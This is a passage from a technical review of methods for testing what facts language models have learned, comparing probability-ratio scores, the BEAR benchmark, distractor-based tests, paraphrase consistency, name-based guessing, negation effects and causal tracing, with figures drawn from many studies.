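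The calibration also looked better because the data were balanced. When Srey and colleagues varied the share of false statements between 10% and 90% and left the prior at zero, the calibration error rose to about 0.4 at the extremes. Setting the prior to the true share reduced the error to as little as 0.04, but a tester would need to know that share, which is already a good deal of information about the answers.

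A low score in Hindi doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the facts. In a further experiment, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to match its evidence for a Hindi statement to its own evidence for the English translation. The training data had no labels for which statements were true. AUROC on new Hindi statements rose from 0.570 to 0.705, compared with 0.879 in English. The model evidently had some ability to tell true from false in English that it didn't show in Hindi before the training.

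### What each comparison cancels

The probability a model assigns to a completion depends not only on whether it has learned the fact, but also on how common the answer is, how strongly the answer is associated with the subject, and how the tester words the sentence. These influences roughly multiply, so taking the ratio of two completions' probabilities approximately cancels the influences that are the same for both.

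| Design | What changes | Frequency of the answer | Subject–object association | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA, Dong and colleagues | Relation | Cancels | Cancels | Stays |
| KaRR | Relation in one ratio, subject in the other | Cancels | Cancels in the relation ratio only | Cancels in the subject ratio only |
| CKA, Schott and colleagues | Object | Stays | Stays | Cancels if it affects both objects equally |
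| *Truth in Contrast* | Words before the claim | Cancels | Cancels | Cancels for the claim, stays for the prefix |

KaRR looks like the most complete of the four, but its geometric mean lets a high ratio make up for a low one. A relation ratio of 5 and a subject ratio of 100 give a score of 22.4, just enough to pass. An answer that the model links strongly to the subject's name could pass this way.

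The choice of design can reverse the verdict on a single fact. Suppose a model gives these (invented) probabilities:

| Prompt | Antarctica | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Cape Monaco is a part of the continent of ___ | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Cape Monaco is far from the continent of ___ | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Changing the object gives a ratio of 0.20 / 0.40, or 0.5, so the model fails, while changing the relation gives 0.20 / 0.05, or 4, so it passes. But "Europe" also passes the relation test, with 0.40 / 0.30, or 1.33. The model would "know" both that the cape is in Antarctica and that it is in Europe. CKA in its original form scores each object separately. This keeps Germany's other neighbours from affecting a correct answer's score, but it also means CKA can accept two answers that exclude each other.

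Comparing the two ratios would resolve this, since 4 divided by 1.33 is 3, which favours Antarctica. The method is like the corrected score of Holtzman and colleagues, but with a false sentence in place of the neutral prompt. It shares the relation test's weakness, since the result depends on which false sentence the tester writes.

In theory, changing the prefix leaves the fewest influences on the score, only those that make a claim more likely to follow the word "false" than the word "true". These probably help the test with a popular myth, because many pages that repeat the myth also call it false. But a true claim that many people dispute would score worse for the same reason.

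### From grammar to facts

Linguists have used comparisons of this kind for years to test grammar, and Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why they work. In their account, a writer first has a message and then puts it into words, usually correctly but sometimes with an error. The probability of a correct sentence is then roughly the probability of its message. For a sentence with one error, it is the probability of the message times a small factor for making that error:

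log P(correct sentence) ≈ log P(message)

log P(sentence with an error) ≈ log P(message) + log(error factor)

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the message and leaves only the error factor, so it doesn't matter whether the sentence is about something common or bizarre.

Comparing the probabilities of two sentences only works if they express nearly the same message, as in a minimal pair, where they differ by a single error. A model may give the incorrect "He went to the store herself" a higher probability than the correct "Cordelia went to the store herself" because "he" is much more common than "Cordelia". GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about more than one moon.

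Hu and colleagues tested the account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. In English, the two models they used picked the correct sentence in about 80% of pairs. When the researchers pooled all the sentences and used probability to separate correct from incorrect ones, AUROC never exceeded 0.75, even with corrections for length and word frequency. As their account predicts, the differences between messages hid the effect of grammar.

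Katz calls the same comparison for facts "a natural extension" of the method. Hu and colleagues write only about grammar, so what follows is an inference from their account. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" are both grammatical, and they express different messages. The relative score therefore compares how probable the two messages are:

relative score ≈ log P(message about Canberra) − log P(message about Sydney)

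Unlike a grammar test, where the probabilities of the messages cancel, this comparison depends only on how probable each message is. If people write that Canberra is the capital a thousand times as often as they write that Sydney is, a model that has learned this will have a relative score of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The comparison identifies the true answer because people mostly write true things about capitals.

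The other two designs have the same problem. Changing the relation compares how often people write that someone belongs to a religion with how often they write that he opposes it, and changing the prefix compares how often people call a claim true with how often they call it false.

### How often a claim is written, and whether it is true

For most facts, the true version is also the common one, so it is hard to tell how much a model's answer depends on truth and how much on repetition. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, separated the two by training small models from scratch on math problems, each with a right and a wrong solution.

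When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule and were as common as the right ones, the models showed no preference for the right ones. When both solutions had the same length, the right one got between 46.7% and 49.3% of the probability, depending on model size. The model preferred the wrong solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions were wrong, and in 90% of pairs when 80% were wrong.

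A version that uses Wikipedia text is closer to a fact test. Krestnikov replaced names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". He then trained models on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs. On new paragraphs, the models scored the original above the altered version in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

The results were very different when the errors were random. The largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, preferred the right solution in 87.4% of pairs. But most of this preference came from comparing the right solution with just one of the possible wrong ones. When Krestnikov added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions the error generator could have produced, the right one had 59.0% of the total, compared with 50% for a model that only copied the frequencies. The model therefore had some preference for the right answer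 beyond frequency, but the comparison of pairs made it look about four times as large.

The same thing could happen with capitals. Suppose 40% of the training texts about Australia's capital named Canberra, and 20% each named Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. A model that copied these frequencies would give Canberra twice the probability of Sydney and pass, although most of those texts were wrong. If all the wrong texts had named Sydney, the same model would fail.

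Krestnikov's models had at most about 3 billion parameters, and the paper makes no claims about commercial ones. But a larger model trained on ordinary text can also give false statements higher probabilities than true ones. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark used negated statements about where cities are and what Spanish words mean in English. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 tended to give the true statements lower log-probabilities, with correlations between truth and log-probability of −0.63 for the cities and −0.89 for the translations. This is probably because "Paris" and "France" often appear together, which makes "Paris is not in France" more probable than "Paris is not in Japan". The model would therefore fail a test that replaced the object in such sentences, even if it had learned where Paris is.

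## BEAR and the Wikidata distractor test: which wrong answers to compare with

*BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) tests whether a model has learned a fact by writing out a full sentence for every answer on a list and comparing the log-probabilities of the sentences. In the paper's illustration, "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" scores −6.2, while the sentences with Bandar Seri Begawan, Thimphu and Buenos Aires score −7.1, −8.4 and −9.8. The item counts as correct because the true sentence scores highest. Its relative score against the runner-up is 0.9, which makes it about two and a half times as probable. The wrong answers in BEAR are the right answers for other subjects of the same relation, here the capitals of Brunei, Bhutan and Argentina.

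LAMA allows only single-token answers, so it would have to leave out Bandar Seri Begawan. BERT's case-sensitive version splits 32% of the names of UN member states into several tokens, and RoBERTa, a similar model, splits 88%. Wiland and colleagues found that a LAMA test of RoBERTa-base would lose 63% of the facts in an average relation. Scoring whole sentences removes this limit and allows the same test to be used for models that predict text from left to right and models that fill gaps.

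### Sentence scores for gap-filling models

The chain rule gives a left-to-right model's probability for a sentence. It doesn't work for BERT, which predicts a hidden token from the words on both sides. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) describes a substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood. The program hides one token, records its log-probability given all the others, puts it back and moves on to the next. Then it adds up the results:

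PLL(sentence) = log p(w₁ | all other tokens) + … + log p(wₙ | all other tokens)

This isn't the logarithm of a real probability, because the words are all used to predict one another. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, show that it badly overrates words with several tokens. BERT splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", and each piece is easy to guess when the other two are visible. With invented numbers, the pieces might get probabilities of 0.90, 0.99 and 0.99, whose logarithms add up to −0.13, while the much more common word "gift" gets 0.05, or −3.0. The correction also hides the later pieces of the same word, so BERT has to predict "so" without seeing "uven" and "ir". If the probability of "so" then drops to 0.002, the total for "souvenir" is about −6.2.

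BEAR uses the corrected version, although the correction made no significant difference to its results when Wiland and colleagues summed the token scores. It did make a difference when they averaged them, but averaging tended to give lower accuracy, so they recommend summing.

They also tried scoring only the answer's tokens in gap-filling models, which would save a lot of computation, but accuracy fell significantly. This is probably because the full score also includes how well "Kampala" predicts "Uganda", which gives a second measure of whether the model connects the two.

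### Balanced answers

In LAMA's relation between places and continents, the answer is Antarctica for 72% of the items. In BEAR, every answer within a relation is correct equally often, so a model that always gives the same answer scores no better than chance. Wiland and colleagues also removed subjects whose names reveal the answer, such as the Apple Watch, and relations that change over time, such as where a person lives. They kept entities whose Wikipedia pages get many visits, since other texts probably mention those entities too.

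BEAR has 7,731 facts in 60 relations, with three templates for each relation. In 46 of the relations, the model chooses between 5 and 25 answers; the other 14 are one-to-one, with 60 answers each. A larger version has 40,916 facts. The researchers checked 100 facts from the larger version by hand and confirmed 96. About 11% had more than one correct answer on the list, compared with 35% for LAMA, where the list is BERT's whole vocabulary.

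| Model | Parameters | BEAR score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 66.9% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 65.4% |
| Gemma | 2 billion | 51.5% |
| OPT | 30 billion | 47.9% |
| OPT | 6.7 billion | 43.8% |
| GPT2-XL | 1.6 billion | 26.2% |
| BERT-large | 335 million | 19.9% |
| GPT2-medium | 355 million | 19.0% |
| Guessing | – | 4.7% |

These models date from early 2024 or before. Within a family, the larger model nearly always scores higher, but newer training helps at least as much as added size. Mistral is about the same size as the smaller OPT model but scores over 20 points higher.

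Scores from different papers don't always match. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports a score of 10.1% for GPT2-medium on BEAR, about half of what Wiland and colleagues report, so the two setups presumably differ.

Wiland and colleagues tested BioGPT to check that BEAR measures what a model has learned from its training text. BioGPT has the architecture of GPT-2 but was trained only on biomedical titles and abstracts. As expected, its two versions scored well below the GPT-2 models in the comparison, at 10.8% and 13.6% against 19.0% and 26.2%. But BioGPT still scored more than twice the guessing rate on questions about films, footballers and rivers. Its training text can hardly have contained many of those facts, so some of the score must come from weaker cues.

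Llama 2's mistakes also show how much the list matters. The 13-billion-parameter model gave a higher probability to "Kazım Ayvaz passed away in Turkey" than to the true answer, Sweden. Ayvaz was a Turkish Olympic medallist, so Turkey is a sensible guess, and the model might well have answered correctly if Turkey hadn't been on the list. On another item, it gave "iOS is developed by Google" a probability of 0.42 and "iOS is developed by Apple Inc" 0.34, with the probabilities scaled to add up to 1 across the listed answers. Llama 2 had very likely learned who makes iOS, but "Apple" is a more natural wording than "Apple Inc", so this looks like surface form competition. For "Ronaldo represents", the model gave Portugal a probability of 0.95, but the database entry was for the Brazilian Ronaldo.

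### Default answers and apparent forgetting

*LM-PUB-QUIZ* (Ploner, Wiland and colleagues, 2025) turned BEAR into a software package that can also test a model repeatedly during training. One experiment replaced the subjects of the continent relation with phrases such as "it" and "the region" to see which continent a model favours when the sentence doesn't name a place. Mistral favoured Europe even more strongly than GPT-2 did, but with the real subjects it got 98% right, compared with 62% for GPT-2. A model can therefore have a strong default answer and still get the facts right. The default determines the answer when the model's evidence about the subject is too weak to outweigh it.

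In another experiment, Ploner and colleagues compared LAMA's method with BEAR's on the same T-REx facts. They trained BERT further on abstracts of physics papers, in several rounds, and measured how much of its original accuracy on those facts remained.

| | LAMA's method (whole vocabulary) | BEAR's method (list of answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the extra training | 31.3% | 40.5% |
| Share of it left after one round | 24% | 72% |
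| Share of it left after four rounds | 4% | 39% |

By LAMA's method, which ranks the whole vocabulary, BERT appeared to have forgotten nearly everything after the training. Its top completions for "The native language of Marie Curie is ___" were now "considered", "discussed" and "presented". BERT had picked up the style of scientific abstracts, and LAMA's method can't distinguish that from losing the fact. Limiting the choices to a list of answers rules out such words. Even with the list, BERT lost more than half of its accuracy, so some of the forgetting was probably real. Guessing explains a small part of the difference between the two results, because it gets about a tenth of the original accuracy with a list and almost none without one.

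With the same method, BERT also scores 40.5% on the T-REx facts but 18.4% on BEAR. Changing only the facts and the answer lists can therefore cut a score by more than half.

### Four ways to pick a wrong answer

BEAR's wrong answers are the right type for the relation, but they may not be plausible for the subject. Anyone who recognises Kampala as an African name can pick it as Uganda's capital over Thimphu, Buenos Aires and Bandar Seri Begawan. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes the same problem with birthplaces, where a person's Persian name gives away the only Iranian city on a random list. It therefore uses harder alternatives that are culturally close to the true answer.

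Ammar Khodja, Ait Gueni Ssaid and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge Assessment of Language Models Using Distractors*, compared several ways of choosing. Their test starts from what they call the plausibility of an answer o after a cloze prompt c:

Pl(o | c) = sum, over all names of o, of P(name, then end of sentence | c)

Adding up the probabilities of an answer's different names lets "UK" and "Britain" count as one answer. Requiring the sentence to end after the name keeps the probability of "Donald Trump Jr." from counting toward "Donald Trump".

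The test then compares the true answer's plausibility with that of n distractors. The strict score, Min@n, is 1 if the true answer is more plausible than all of them and 0 otherwise. The average score, Avg@n, is the share of distractors that are less plausible than the true answer. If the true answer is more plausible than 18 of 20 distractors, its average score is 0.9 and its strict score is 0. With 20 distractors and random plausibilities, the expected average score would be 0.5 and the expected strict score would be 1/21, or about 0.05. When a fact has several cloze prompts, the final score is the mean over them.

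A distractor must have the same type as the true answer, share no name with it and make the statement false according to Wikidata. For the president of the USA, who was Donald Trump in the researchers' copy of the database from January 2021, the four methods produce lists like these:

| Method | Some of the distractors |
|---|---|
| Random | Hugo Heermann, Lucien Carr, Gilles Simeoni |
| Semantically similar | Barron Trump, Ivanka Trump, Joe Biden |
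| Formerly true, then similar | Barack Obama, George W. Bush, Bill Clinton |
| The model's own favourites | Barack Obama, George W. Bush, Kim Jong-un |

The random method can pick any person. The similarity method describes each entity by its relations and the entities they link to, gives rare features more weight, and picks the entities that overlap most with the true answer. The model-based method searches for the continuations of the prompt that the model gives the highest probability, allowing only names of the right type. An exact search would take too long, so it keeps only the n most probable partial continuations at each step. For the presidency, the wrong answers this search found with Pythia-12B also included the swimmer Michael Phelps.

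Formerly true answers make hard distractors, but preferring one doesn't clearly show that a model lacks the current fact. Texts correctly called Obama the president for eight years, so a model that prefers him may have learned both presidencies but seen more text about the earlier one. Only about 1% of Wikidata's facts have a formerly true alternative. On 1,000 facts that do, choosing former answers first as distractors lowered Pythia-6.9B's strict score against one distractor by 0.17, compared with choosing by similarity alone.

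Distractors drawn from the model's own predictions were the hardest. On a general sample of 1,000 facts, the first such distractor scored higher than the true answer about 60% of the time, so Pythia-6.9B's strict score with one distractor was about 0.40. The score had levelled off near 0.35 by 100 distractors.

Ammar Khodja and colleagues take this as a sign that the model gets some facts right however many distractors are added. But if the search were exact, the curve would be completely flat, because a true answer that is more probable than the top wrong answer is also more probable than every other wrong answer. The small drop from 0.40 to 0.35 must come from the search, which finds more probable wrong answers when it keeps more continuations. The strict score is then roughly the share of facts for which the model ranks the true answer first among all entities of the right type. This is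 LAMA's top-one measure with a list of entities in place of the vocabulary.

They also tested five sizes of Pythia and found that scores rose slowly with size. Extrapolating from this trend, they estimate that a model would need 2 × 10¹⁹ parameters to reach an average score of 0.9 against 20 favourites. All five versions saw the same amount of text, though, so the estimate covers only changes in size. The BEAR scores of Mistral and OPT show how much other changes can improve results.

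### Do the scores agree with people?

Dong and colleagues, who developed KaRR, collected human ratings of GPT2-XL's factual knowledge. One group of annotators wrote prompts for each fact and adjusted them until the model produced the right type of answer. Another group marked the answers right or wrong, and the average mark became the fact's rating. Ammar Khodja and colleagues used 210 of these facts to compare several measures.

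They report Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of facts that two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.28 means that the two scores rank 64% of the pairs in the same order.

| Measure | Kendall's τ with human ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 grading the model's answers | 0.293 |
| Distractors: the model's own favourites | 0.282 |
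| Probability of the true answer | 0.262 |
| Distractors: formerly true, then similar | 0.242 |
| Distractors: random | 0.225 |
| Precision at n, as in LAMA | 0.185 |
| KaRR | 0.104 |

The relative test with random distractors agreed with human ratings less well than plain probability, which is an absolute score, even though the researchers tuned the number of distractors to fit the ratings and plain probability has nothing to tune. Random distractors needed about 130 per fact for their best result. When the distractors were the wrong answers the model gave the highest probability, about 15 per fact came close to their own best result.

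Suppose a model asked for the current president gives Obama a probability of 0.40 and Trump, the correct answer, 0.20 (invented numbers). It will usually write "Obama", which the annotators mark as wrong. The model easily passes a test that compares Trump with Hugo Heermann, a violinist, but fails one that compares Trump with Obama, which matches the annotators' judgment. Trump's plain probability of 0.20 at least reflects that other answers received most of the probability. A relative score cancels influences that affect both answers, but if the alternative is an unlikely one, the score also leaves out the main reason the model would answer wrongly, which is that it finds another wrong answer more probable than the true one.

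The differences are small, however. With 210 facts, sampling error alone can easily shift a τ by about 0.05, which is more than the gap between random distractors and plain probability. The annotators who marked the replies agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). All the correlations are low and concern one model from 2019. The ratings also measure what GPT2-XL writes, so they miss any fact that it stored but didn't write.

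KaRR's result is the most surprising, since Dong and colleagues had reported a τ of 0.43 on the full set of 410 facts. Ammar Khodja and colleagues say they couldn't reproduce that figure. The smaller sample can't plausibly explain such a large gap, and the cause is still unknown. In Dong and colleagues' comparison, the average probability of the true answer over several prompts came second, with a τ of 0.32, so plain probability did well in both studies.

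### Bad sentences and different sentences

Templates often produce clumsy sentences. The template that gives "Washington is located in the United States" also gives "Tokyo is located in the Japan". A researcher on the distractor study checked 77 template sentences and found at least one error in 45.5% of them. All the errors were minor, mostly missing articles and wrong verb forms.

The team then scored 32 flawed sentences and their corrected versions. The two sets of scores had a τ of 0.92 for the distractor test using the wrong answers the model rated most probable, compared with 0.63 for plain probability and 0.58 for the GPT-3.5 judge. A stray "the" makes nearly every country less probable, so it changes the absolute score far more than the order of the countries. The effect doesn't cancel completely, because "the" fits the Netherlands better than Japan. Part of the stability also comes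 from the coarser scale. The best settings used the strict score, which is pass or fail for a single sentence and changes only when an error reverses the order of two answers.

A model can also give different answers when the same fact is worded in two correct ways. For *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) wrote and collected 328 templates for 38 relations to express each fact in several ways. Their benchmark, ParaRel, compares the model's answers for every pair of wordings, such as "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on". The consistency score uses only the 31 relations in which each subject has one correct answer, and the model can choose only among answers that occur in the relation.

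BERT-large gave the same answer in 61.1% of the pairs. It got 48.1% of the facts right with LAMA's original templates, 65.7% with at least one wording and only 29.5% with every wording. The share of facts it "knows" therefore depends on the scoring rule. Accepting a correct answer to any wording gives credit for lucky guesses, while requiring correct answers to every wording rejects a fact because of a single odd template.

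Consistency alone isn't a sign of knowledge either. A program that always gives the relation's most common answer is 100% consistent but 23.1% accurate. Consistency and accuracy are still connected. BERT-large's answers matched in 65.2% of the pairs for facts it got right at least once, compared with only 48.1% for facts it never got right.

Newer models seem less sensitive to wording, at least in one example from BEAR. When Wiland and colleagues changed "[X] is the capital of [Y]" to "[Y] has its governmental seat in [X]", BERT-base's score dropped from 63% to 20%, while Llama 2's didn't drop.

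Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, use the disagreement between wordings to improve a model's confidence scores. They apply the softmax function to the scores of all the listed answers, which would give Kampala a confidence of 0.65 in the four-way example above. With a single template, most models are overconfident. It works better to average the confidence over five templates, counting zero for each template that led to a different answer. If a model gives Kampala a confidence of 0.9 with three wordings and ranks another city first with the other two, the averaged confidence is 0.54. This method reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.114 to 0.034 for Qwen3.5 9B, and from 0.452 to a still poor 0.198 for BERT-large.

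### Lists of facts instead of sentences

In *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025) give the model a list such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein" and compare the probabilities of possible next entries. The model has to infer from the examples that the numbers are birth years. They avoid templates partly because a carefully chosen one can give away part of the answer. For example, the template "is elected", which earlier researchers had found to work well for positions people hold, rules out professors.

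A short list of examples can be ambiguous. After "Albert Einstein 1879, Peter Grünberg", Llama 2 7B continued with 2007, the year Grünberg won the Nobel Prize. With four examples, it gave his birth year, 1939. When three of the four examples had false years, it gave 2007 again. Wu and colleagues used 50 examples, which was enough for all the models they tried. Adding invented people to a long list did little harm, but adding false birth years for real people made the correct years around them much less probable.

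In the main comparison, four models had to pick the true answer from 100 candidates, and the 99 wrong ones came from other facts of the same relation. Accuracy was 78% with lists, 71% with handwritten templates and 50% with templates a program extracted from text. When the models wrote their answers freely, accuracy fell to 61%, 45% and 32%. So the choice of prompt mattered less when the test supplied the candidates.

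The comparison somewhat favours the lists, because they came with 50 solved examples and the templates came with none. For one relation, the original broadcaster of a programme, the researchers also tested lists with template wording between the subject and object of each example. Lists without this wording did about as well as lists with it, and better for some models. So most of the lists' advantage over the templates probably came from the examples rather than from leaving out the words.

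The two formats also test slightly different things. A model that completes "France Paris; Spain Madrid; Germany" with "Berlin" has matched a pattern between countries and cities. Wu and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether the model connects the pattern with the word "capital", which a template would test.

They used the lists to compare 49 open models on 20,000 facts. Llama 2 70B reached 84.6% accuracy, and the largest Pythia model reached 64.8%. They also report that the largest Pythia model got right only 40% of the facts that the smallest one got right, and they conclude that models of different sizes remember different facts. But 40% is lower than the large model's accuracy on all facts, and the same pattern appears in every model family they list. This would mean that larger models do worse on facts that smaller ones know than on facts in general, so the figure more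 likely reflects how they calculated it.

In almost every case, instruction-tuned models scored below the base models they came from. Wu and colleagues conclude that the tuning reduces the knowledge one can extract, though a bare list of names and years also differs from the questions a chat model normally answers. The KaRR results were mixed. Among models with 13 billion parameters, the share of facts counted as known was 13.9% for LLaMA, compared with 8.2% for Alpaca and 19.5% for Vicuna, both instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA.

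## Fact recall, heuristics and guesswork: right answers without a stored fact

BEAR leaves out the Apple Watch because its name gives away the manufacturer. Other names give subtler clues. For example, a model can get a person's native language right just because the name sounds French. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025) tried to separate such answers from recalled facts and to find out whether the two look different inside the model. They detected such answers with methods from two earlier studies of BERT. A separate study found that BERT also often ignored the word "not".

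### Guessing from the name

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) compares BERT to a quiz contestant who correctly says that the actor Jean Marais spoke French, then says that Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, spoke Italian. The contestant scores 50% but probably didn't know the first answer either. BERT-base gave the same two answers. It also answered Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane, though both spoke French.

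To measure how much such guessing added to LAMA scores, Poerner and colleagues removed questions whose answers could be guessed from the subject's name. One filter removed the 12% of facts whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat". Another had BERT complete prompts such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___" and removed the fact if the true answer was among BERT's top three predictions for either part of the name. This filter alone removed 58% of the native-language questions.

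BERT-base scored 29.2% on the original questions and 20.2% on the remaining ones, which the researchers call LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names". The names probably explain most of this drop, because a version of BERT that received a vector learned from Wikipedia instead of each subject's name dropped only from 29.1% to 28.2%. If the remaining questions were simply harder, that version would probably have dropped more. BERT may still have learned some of the deleted facts. It may well have learned Jean Marais's native language from texts about him, but a correct answer isn't good evidence of that.

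In *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024) found a smaller drop for Llama 2 7B than for BERT-base. With answers limited to words of the right type, Llama 2's score fell from 51.9% on LAMA to 46.7% on LAMA-UHN, while BERT-base's fell from 37.1% to 27.2%. But LAMA-UHN was filtered using BERT's associations with names, and Llama 2 may have different ones.

Newer models can often predict a person's nationality from their name. Inoshita (2026), in *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, gave GPT-4.1-mini only a person's name and a list of 99 nationalities, and it picked the right one 76% of the time. The best model trained only on name–nationality pairs, a simple classifier that uses letter patterns, got 48%. Some of the gap may come from GPT-4.1-mini recalling facts about some of the people named.

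### Guessing from the prompt

In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) gave BERT-large prompts with no subject, such as "___ was born in ___". They compared the probabilities for the second gap with the answers BERT gave when the prompt named a real subject. The two distributions had a correlation above 0.6 in more than half of the relations.

They also built WIKI-UNI, a dataset with LAMA's 41 relations in which every answer within a relation is correct equally often. BERT-large scored 30.4% on LAMA but only 16.5% on WIKI-UNI. The five most common correct answers in a WIKI-UNI relation cover 8% of the questions on average, while the five answers BERT gave most often made up 52% of its predictions.

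Some of the gains Jiang and colleagues got from better prompts also look doubtful. For the relation between people and the places where they worked, changing "used to work in" to "was born in" raised accuracy on LAMA from 11.0% to 40.3%. The new prompt is about birthplace, not workplace, but the answers the model tends to give to it happen to match the dataset better.

The subject must matter a good deal to BERT's answers, because always giving the most common answer would score only 1.7% on WIKI-UNI, about a tenth of BERT's score. Cao and colleagues therefore go somewhat too far when they call BERT's method "guided guessing", in which the prompt supplies the likely answers and the subject has only a moderate influence. WIKI-UNI's answers are also rarer, so its facts are probably less well known, which would explain part of why BERT scores lower on it than on LAMA.

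Xu and colleagues retested prompt bias on Llama 2 7B. They subtracted the model's internal representation of the prompt without a subject from its representation of the full prompt. On WIKI-UNI, this raised the score from 27.5% to 31.9%. On LAMA, where the answer that the prompt makes most likely without a subject is often correct, it lowered the score from 51.9% to 48.4%. The changes for BERT-base were about the same size, so although the newer model recalled more facts, it wasn't clearly less biased by the prompt.

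### Negated and misprimed sentences

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) inserted "not" into LAMA's sentences. BERT-large completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", and gave it a slightly higher log-probability in the negated sentence (−0.3 versus −0.5). Its top answer was the same with and without "not" in 45% of cases for relations where many subjects share one object, and in 54% for many-to-many relations.

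A second experiment used questions that BERT-large had answered correctly, but with a misleading word, or "misprime", in front. After "Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of", Moscow's log-probability was −1.2, which was 0.4 higher than Kiev's. With "Kiev?" added in front, it was 6.1 lower than Kiev's. For relations where many subjects share one object, a random word such as "Dinosaurs?" made BERT fail 22% of the questions it had got right. A wrong answer that BERT had already ranked highly made it fail 60%, or 41% when 20 neutral sentences separated the misprime from the question.

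*Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Any word that appeared earlier in the prompt, even a random one, became more probable as a completion, sometimes by a factor of 10 to 100. The score of the correct answer changed little. If the earlier word were the alternative in a relative test, an increase of that size would reduce the true answer's margin by roughly 2.3 to 4.6 in natural-log probability. That could turn a narrow pass into a failure, but a model that gives the true answer a large enough margin would still pass.

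The weakness with negation persists in models from 2026. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When GPT-5.6 Luna had answered the ordinary question correctly, it repeated that answer to the negated one 52% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40% of the time, and the eight models ranged from 37% to 71%. The six open models repeated their answer more often when they had been more confident of it. So failing the negated question is poor evidence that a model doesn't know the fact.

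In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six open models by comparing the scores of two completions, such as "frog" and "mammal", after "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and after the same sentence with "not". The models preferred the right completion in 92% to 97% of the positive sentences but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. But adding "not" moved the difference between the two scores in the right direction in 95% to 98% of the pairs. If "frog" leads "mammal" by 4 in the positive sentence and by 1 in the negated one (invented numbers), the model has responded to "not" but still prefers the wrong completion. When the researchers disabled attention in the later layers, which stops the model from moving information between words there, accuracy on negated sentences rose to between 64% and 69%.

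### Sorting predictions into four kinds

Saynova and colleagues built separate datasets for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, because each model has its own biases and stored facts. They asked whether a prediction completes a fact, whether the model makes it confidently, and whether it could come from a cue. They measured confidence by how well the model's predictions agreed across paraphrases from ParaRel.

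| Kind of prediction | Rule for choosing examples | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Generic text | The next word in a Wikipedia sentence isn't a name or number | "Nara also enjoyed success in the **singles**" |
| Guesswork | Obscure subject; answer in the top three for only one wording | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in **Russia**" (wrong) |
| Heuristic guess | Invented subject; answer in the top three for at least five wordings; one type of cue | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of **Japan**" |
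| Exact recall | Well-known subject; correct answer in the top three for at least five wordings; no cue | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of **Singapore**" |

The fact prompts cover seven relations, including birthplace, citizenship and field of work. Wikipedia page views determine whether a subject counts as well known. Three filters detect cues. The first checks whether the answer overlaps with the subject's name, and the second checks whether the model associates the name with the city or country given as the answer. The third replaces the subject with a word such as "He" or "It" and checks whether the answer is still among the model's top ten predictions.

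The invented subjects are the most useful part of the design because no model can have learned facts about them. The researchers used a name generator to create people, towns, bands and companies, and checked that none of the names matched a Wikidata entry. GPT-2 XL still gave consistent answers across paraphrases for 1,868 combinations of subject, relation and answer, and Llama 2 13B did so for 2,062. Agreement between paraphrases therefore can't show that a model has stored a fact.

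The filters also missed some cues. For GPT-2 XL, they detected no cue in 1,771 confident predictions about invented subjects. In some of these, the model gave philosophy as the field of the invented "Nina Schopenhauer", presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer.

The four sets don't cover every prediction. They leave out correct predictions about people like Jean Marais, who is well known and has a name that hints at the answer. Testers most need to tell recall from guessing in these cases.

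### What recall looks like inside the model

Causal tracing, a method that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, measures which parts of a model matter for a prediction. The researcher adds noise to the subject, which usually makes the model's answer less probable, and then restores one internal state from the undisturbed run. The normalised effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

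effect = (P after restoring − P with noise) / |P without noise − P with noise|

If noise lowers an answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.10 and restoring one state brings it back to 0.35, the effect is 0.5, because restoring the state recovers half of the lost probability. Meng and colleagues found large effects in the middle layers at the last token of the subject and concluded that the model retrieves the fact there.

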